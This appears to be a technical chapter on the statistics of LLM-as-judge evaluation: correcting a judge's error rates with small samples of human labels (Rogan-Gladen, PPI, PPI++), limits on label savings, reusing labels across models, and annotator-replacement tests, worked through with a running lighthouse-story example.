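Some studies give people and LLM judges different criteria, which makes disagreement between them hard to interpret. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026), five models read interviews with mathematics teachers and explained in one sentence what the speaker meant by each remark. The instructions asked for the meaning behind the words rather than a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all 3,560 sentences, and trained evaluators scored 60 of them, with three people reading each one.

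The judge's scores, averaged by model, followed the broad direction of the human ratings but differed substantially in size. On individual remarks, its faithfulness and correctness scores often didn't match people's, especially when an interpretation was nuanced or not literal. Its coherence scores were closest to the human ratings across models.

The criteria may explain some of this. The judge defined faithfulness as staying grounded in the context and adding nothing unsupported. The closest criterion people used was whether the sentence captured what the speaker intended. Suppose a teacher says, "Well, they all got the answer," and a model writes that she doubts her students understood the method. A person who has read the interview might give this full marks for accuracy, while a judge looking for unsupported additions could reasonably object because the teacher never mentioned doubt.

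Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models rather than to replace human readers. That seems sensible, but even the agreement on models rests on only 12 human-rated sentences for each of five models. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence, which any judge should detect whether or not it can recognize a good interpretation. To test whether it can, the human evaluators and the judge would need to score the same complete sentences using the same definition of accuracy.

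## Correcting an LLM judge with a small set of human labels

When people and a judge have answered the same question about the same outputs, an evaluator can use their disagreements both to decide whether to trust the judge and to correct its total.

Suppose a company has 1,000 lighthouse stories and wants to know how many meet the loneliness requirement. The judge reads them all and passes 820. The company then picks 200 of the 1,000 at random and has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts:

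| | People: met | People: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 152 | 16 | 168 |
| Judge: not met | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good stories it passes, is 152/160, or 0.95. Its *specificity*, the share of violations it catches, is 24/40, or 0.60. These error rates are about the same as those estimated earlier for Gemini 3 Pro, a strong judge, on IF-RewardBench.

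The stories have to be picked at random because a company that labelled only those the judge had failed would never find the violations the judge had missed. Hiding the judge's verdicts from the labellers matters because people lean towards a verdict they can see. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of LLMs that recommend titles from a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and so pulled the labels towards it. This bias makes a judge look more accurate than it is, so the correction is too small.

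### Working back from the judge's error rates

Let $\theta$ be the true share of stories that meet the requirement, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $s$ of the good stories and a share $1-c$ of the violations, so its overall pass rate $p$ is:

$$p = s\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

For the company's stories, that is (0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.42/0.55, or 76.4%.

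This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges and points out that an uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. This judge's uncorrected rate is right only when the true rate is about 89%, where missed violations and false alarms cancel out. It would be 73% for a model that meets the requirement 60% of the time, and 94% for one that meets it 98% of the time.

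The denominator is Youden's J, which also determines balanced accuracy. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies errors in the other figures. Specificity is often the least certain of these because violations are scarce. If the judge catches 24 of 40 violations, specificity could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, and that uncertainty alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from 67% to 81%. In the recommender audit, one catalogue had only three labelled examples for estimating specificity, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

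Lee and colleagues suggest adjusting how many good and bad outputs people label. For this judge, their rule gives about 77 violations and 123 good stories instead of 40 and 160, which would narrow the interval by about a tenth. It is hard to find 77 violations without using the judge to pick them, which would distort the estimated error rates. Stories deliberately written to fail help only if they resemble the model's own failures.

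### Correcting by the average difference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need separate error rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists many later uses in testing AI systems. The evaluator adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts to the judge's overall rate. If $j_i$ is the judge's verdict on story $i$ and $h_i$ is the human label, each 1 or 0, with $N$ stories in total and $n$ labelled ones:

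$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (h_i - j_i)$$

The judge passed 84% of the 200 labelled stories and people passed 80%, so we subtract the difference of 4 percentage points from 82% to get an estimate of 78%. The same formula works for scores on a scale.

PPI gives 78% and Rogan-Gladen 76.4% because they treat one small discrepancy differently. The judge passed 84% of the labelled stories but 82% of all the stories, so the labelled ones may have been slightly better than the rest. Both estimates start from the 80% that people passed and adjust it for this gap:

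$$\hat{\theta} = 0.80 + \lambda\,(0.82 - 0.84)$$

PPI uses a weight $\lambda$ of 1. Rogan-Gladen uses 1/J, or 1.82, because a one-point change in the true rate moves this judge's pass rate by only 0.55 points. The larger weight would be right if the whole gap came from a real difference between the stories, but some of it probably comes from chance, since the judge may have made a few more generous mistakes on the labelled stories than on the others.

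A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. Here that weight is about 0.65, which gives the same answer as a simple hand calculation. People passed 90% of the labelled stories that the judge had passed (152 of 168) and 25% of those it had failed (8 of 32). Applying these shares to the judge's 820 passes and 180 failures gives about 742 + 45 = 787 good stories.

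| Method | Weight on the gap | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 80.0% | 74% to 86% |
| PPI++ | 0.65 | 78.7% | 74% to 83% |
| PPI | 1 | 78.0% | 73% to 83% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.82 | 76.4% | 69% to 84% |

These intervals account for random variation in which stories the model wrote and which ones people labelled. The judge's uncorrected 82% would have the narrowest interval, 80% to 84%, but only because it ignores the judge's errors.

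The four estimates are well within each other's margins, so the company should choose a method before it sees the results. Rogan-Gladen is the least precise, and its interval is wider than the one from the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large random samples PPI is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the judge makes mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for Rogan-Gladen to beat the same number of human labels used alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

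The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval. It repeatedly redraws the data at random and recalculates the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses it for a classifier that looked for similar pairs among 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The program redrew 82 papers with replacement 10,000 times, redrew the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, and took the middle 95% of the corrected rates as the interval. Redrawing whole papers accounts for the fact that pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. A company with several stories for each prompt should redraw prompts for the same reason.

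A corrected total doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. If the lighthouse company wants to publish only good stories, it still has to deal with the one in ten that the judge wrongly passed.

### How many labels a judge can save

The judge's verdicts on the 800 unlabelled stories cost very little, but they don't add much information. With PPI++, combining them with the company's 200 human labels is about as informative as having 280 human labels and no judge. Running the judge on a million more stories would raise that figure only to about 310.

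Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then however many outputs the judge reads, it can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most:

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

The correlation in the lighthouse example is 0.60, so the limit is about 1.56. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes/no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, unless it uses further information about the outputs.

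Their main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of human labels needed. This is because $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's outputs pass.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model violates a requirement in 10 of 100 stories and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. If the judge catches every violation, its 10 mistakes are all false alarms, so it flags 20 stories and half of its flags are wrong. If it catches only six violations, it misses four and its other six mistakes are false alarms, so half of its flags are still wrong. The effective number of labels rises by a factor of 1.8 in the first case and less in the second. If the judge flags nothing, it still agrees with people 90% of the time but saves no labels.

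The limit therefore matters most when a model already meets nearly all of its requirements. If the model meets a requirement 95% of the time, a judge that agrees with people on 93% of stories can't even halve the number of human labels needed. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models either, because the judge's errors may favour one model. With 95% agreement and no correction, the ranking is certain to be correct only if the models' true rates differ by more than ten points.

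In practice, the savings were often smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench. With yes/no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

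Checking text against a specification can be easier than writing text that meets it, and in that case the limit of two doesn't apply. For example, noticing a pirate villain in a story is much easier than writing a good story without one. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the highest possible factor rises from two to eight. The lighthouse judge is more accurate than the model, since it agrees with people on 88% of stories and the model meets the specification on 80%. The judge's factor is still only 1.56 because it misses many violations.

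### Labels from another model

After labelling 200 stories from one model, a company may want to reuse those labels for the next model. Lee and colleagues argue that Rogan-Gladen has an advantage here. Suppose the new model meets the requirement only 60% of the time, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge then passes 73% of the new model's stories. Rogan-Gladen corrects this to (0.73 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 60%, which is the true rate. PPI with the old labels subtracts the same four points as before and gives 69%, because the judge's average error depends on how often the model violates the requirement.

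Assuming that the judge's error rates stay the same is a strong assumption. Judges do worse on outputs from better models, whose violations are subtler. Suppose the new model meets the requirement 80% of the time but the judge catches only 40% of its violations. The judge then passes 88% of outputs, and Rogan-Gladen with the old specificity gives 87%, which removes almost none of the error.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing labels can even reverse a comparison. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. Mistral Large was a poor judge of both models but especially of Gemma, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

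| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction with shared labels made the error much larger, and its confidence interval still excluded the true value. Only PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly, but it overestimated the size.

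Biology was an extreme case because the judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, the judge was better, and its error rates for the two models weren't detectably different. But Rogan-Gladen with shared labels still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead when the models were practically tied. PPI++ with separate labels gave Qwen a 0.9-point lead, well within the margin of error.

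Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model before sharing any labels, and reporting those rates with their intervals. This reduces the savings from sharing. If J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than searching for the method that gives the most favourable result.

### Replacing one of the readers

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge could replace one of the people on a panel. The test usually needs at least three people and 50 to 100 outputs.

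Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have each labelled 100 lighthouse stories. The evaluator leaves Carla out and checks, for each story, whether her label or the judge's agrees with more of the other two. Then the evaluator computes two shares. One is how often the judge does at least as well as Carla ($\rho^{\text{judge}}$), and the other is how often Carla does at least as well as the judge ($\rho^{\text{Carla}}$). Ties count in both. The judge beats Carla if a statistical test supports:

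$$\rho^{\text{judge}} > \rho^{\text{Carla}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects how much cheaper the judge is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The evaluator repeats the comparison for Ana and Ben, adjusts for having run three tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of the people.

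The size of the allowance can decide whether the judge passes. Suppose the judge does better than Carla on 6 stories, worse on 9 and equally well on 85, with the same counts for Ana and Ben. It fails with an allowance of 0.1 and passes with 0.2. So a judge that "beats" a person may be slightly worse but much cheaper.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, but at least one passed on each of the other eight. With four examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval. Results varied by criterion within a dataset. When the models rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all of them passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on four of the other nine criteria.

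The test has a weakness for checking requirements when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of the 100 stories violate the requirement, and each person independently catches 70% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good stories. A judge that always answers "met" would do better than Carla on about 4.7 stories and worse on about 3.4, because she loses more comparisons through false alarms on the 90 good stories than she gains by catching violations. That judge would probably pass even with an allowance of 0.1.

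Something similar seems to have happened on SummEval. Mistral-7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores, but it did at least as well as a randomly chosen person 62% of the time, more often than any other model. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and did at least as well as a randomly chosen person 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to unbalanced ratings and offer a version of the test that adjusts for them. An evaluator checking requirements should use that version and report how many violations the judge catches.

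The original test needs people who have labelled many of the same outputs. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement by comparing agreement within a panel of people before and after an LLM is added. About 100 labelled items are often enough. According to the paper, the test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with the people, and passing means little if the people hardly agree with each other.

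### When more than one answer is right

All of these methods treat each human label as the right answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a criterion allows more than one right answer.

Suppose the rubric doesn't say whether a gull that steals is a villain. Every reader thinks either answer is reasonable, but the form accepts only one, and they all choose "no villain". Judge A also considers either answer reasonable but picks "villain" when forced to choose. Judge B accepts only "no villain". On stories with such a gull, judge B agrees with people 100% of the time and judge A never does, even though judge A interprets the criterion as people do. If the company wants to remove every story that someone could reasonably read as having a villain but chooses a judge by the usual agreement score, it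 will choose judge B, which removes none of these stories.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable (a *response set*). They compared eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks, asking each judge for both a single answer and a response set. On a task of labelling toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by agreement with people's single answers and Mistral Small ranked second to last. When the comparison used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's.

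Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets in that comparison, including how often people would have accepted another answer, because the existing datasets contained only single answers. The 30% therefore shows how large the loss from forcing a choice can be, rather than its usual size. In some tasks, both methods picked the same judge.

The judges' own response sets were real and varied widely. For the fluency of news summaries, the estimated chance that a judge who gave a negative answer would also accept a positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Choosing a judge by one common measure of agreement added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, even assuming that people would have accepted only the answers they gave.

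It is still best to settle unclear cases, such as the gull, in the rubric, or to add a clearly defined "maybe". When that isn't possible, raters can give response sets. If a company already has thousands of single answers, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both a single answer and a response set for a small subset of outputs. In their simulations, doing this for about 100 outputs worked nearly as well as having response sets for all of them.

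### Errors that no correction removes

A correction brings the judge's total closer to what the human labellers would have said about all the outputs. If they are the wrong people for the task, it brings the total closer to the wrong answer. If the SummEval crowdworkers were the standard, for example, a judge that agreed with the experts would look badly biased, and the correction would remove the information that made it useful. Careful labellers also miss violations. If a model violates a requirement in 30 of 100 stories and the labellers overlook three in ten of those violations, even a perfect correction gives a pass rate of 79% instead of 70%. The interval around that figure doesn't account for the labellers' mistakes.

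The correction cannot detect a missing criterion, because it relies on disagreements between people and the judge. Both will pass the story that ends with the capital of Norway.

The labelled outputs also have to resemble the full set being judged, so a new prompt needs new labels. Suppose the new stories convey loneliness through long descriptions of the sea, which the judge tends to misread. The old labelled stories contain no such descriptions, so the company could get a narrow interval around the wrong rate. Fiedler notes that checking the judge's error rates on the labelled outputs wouldn't reveal the problem.
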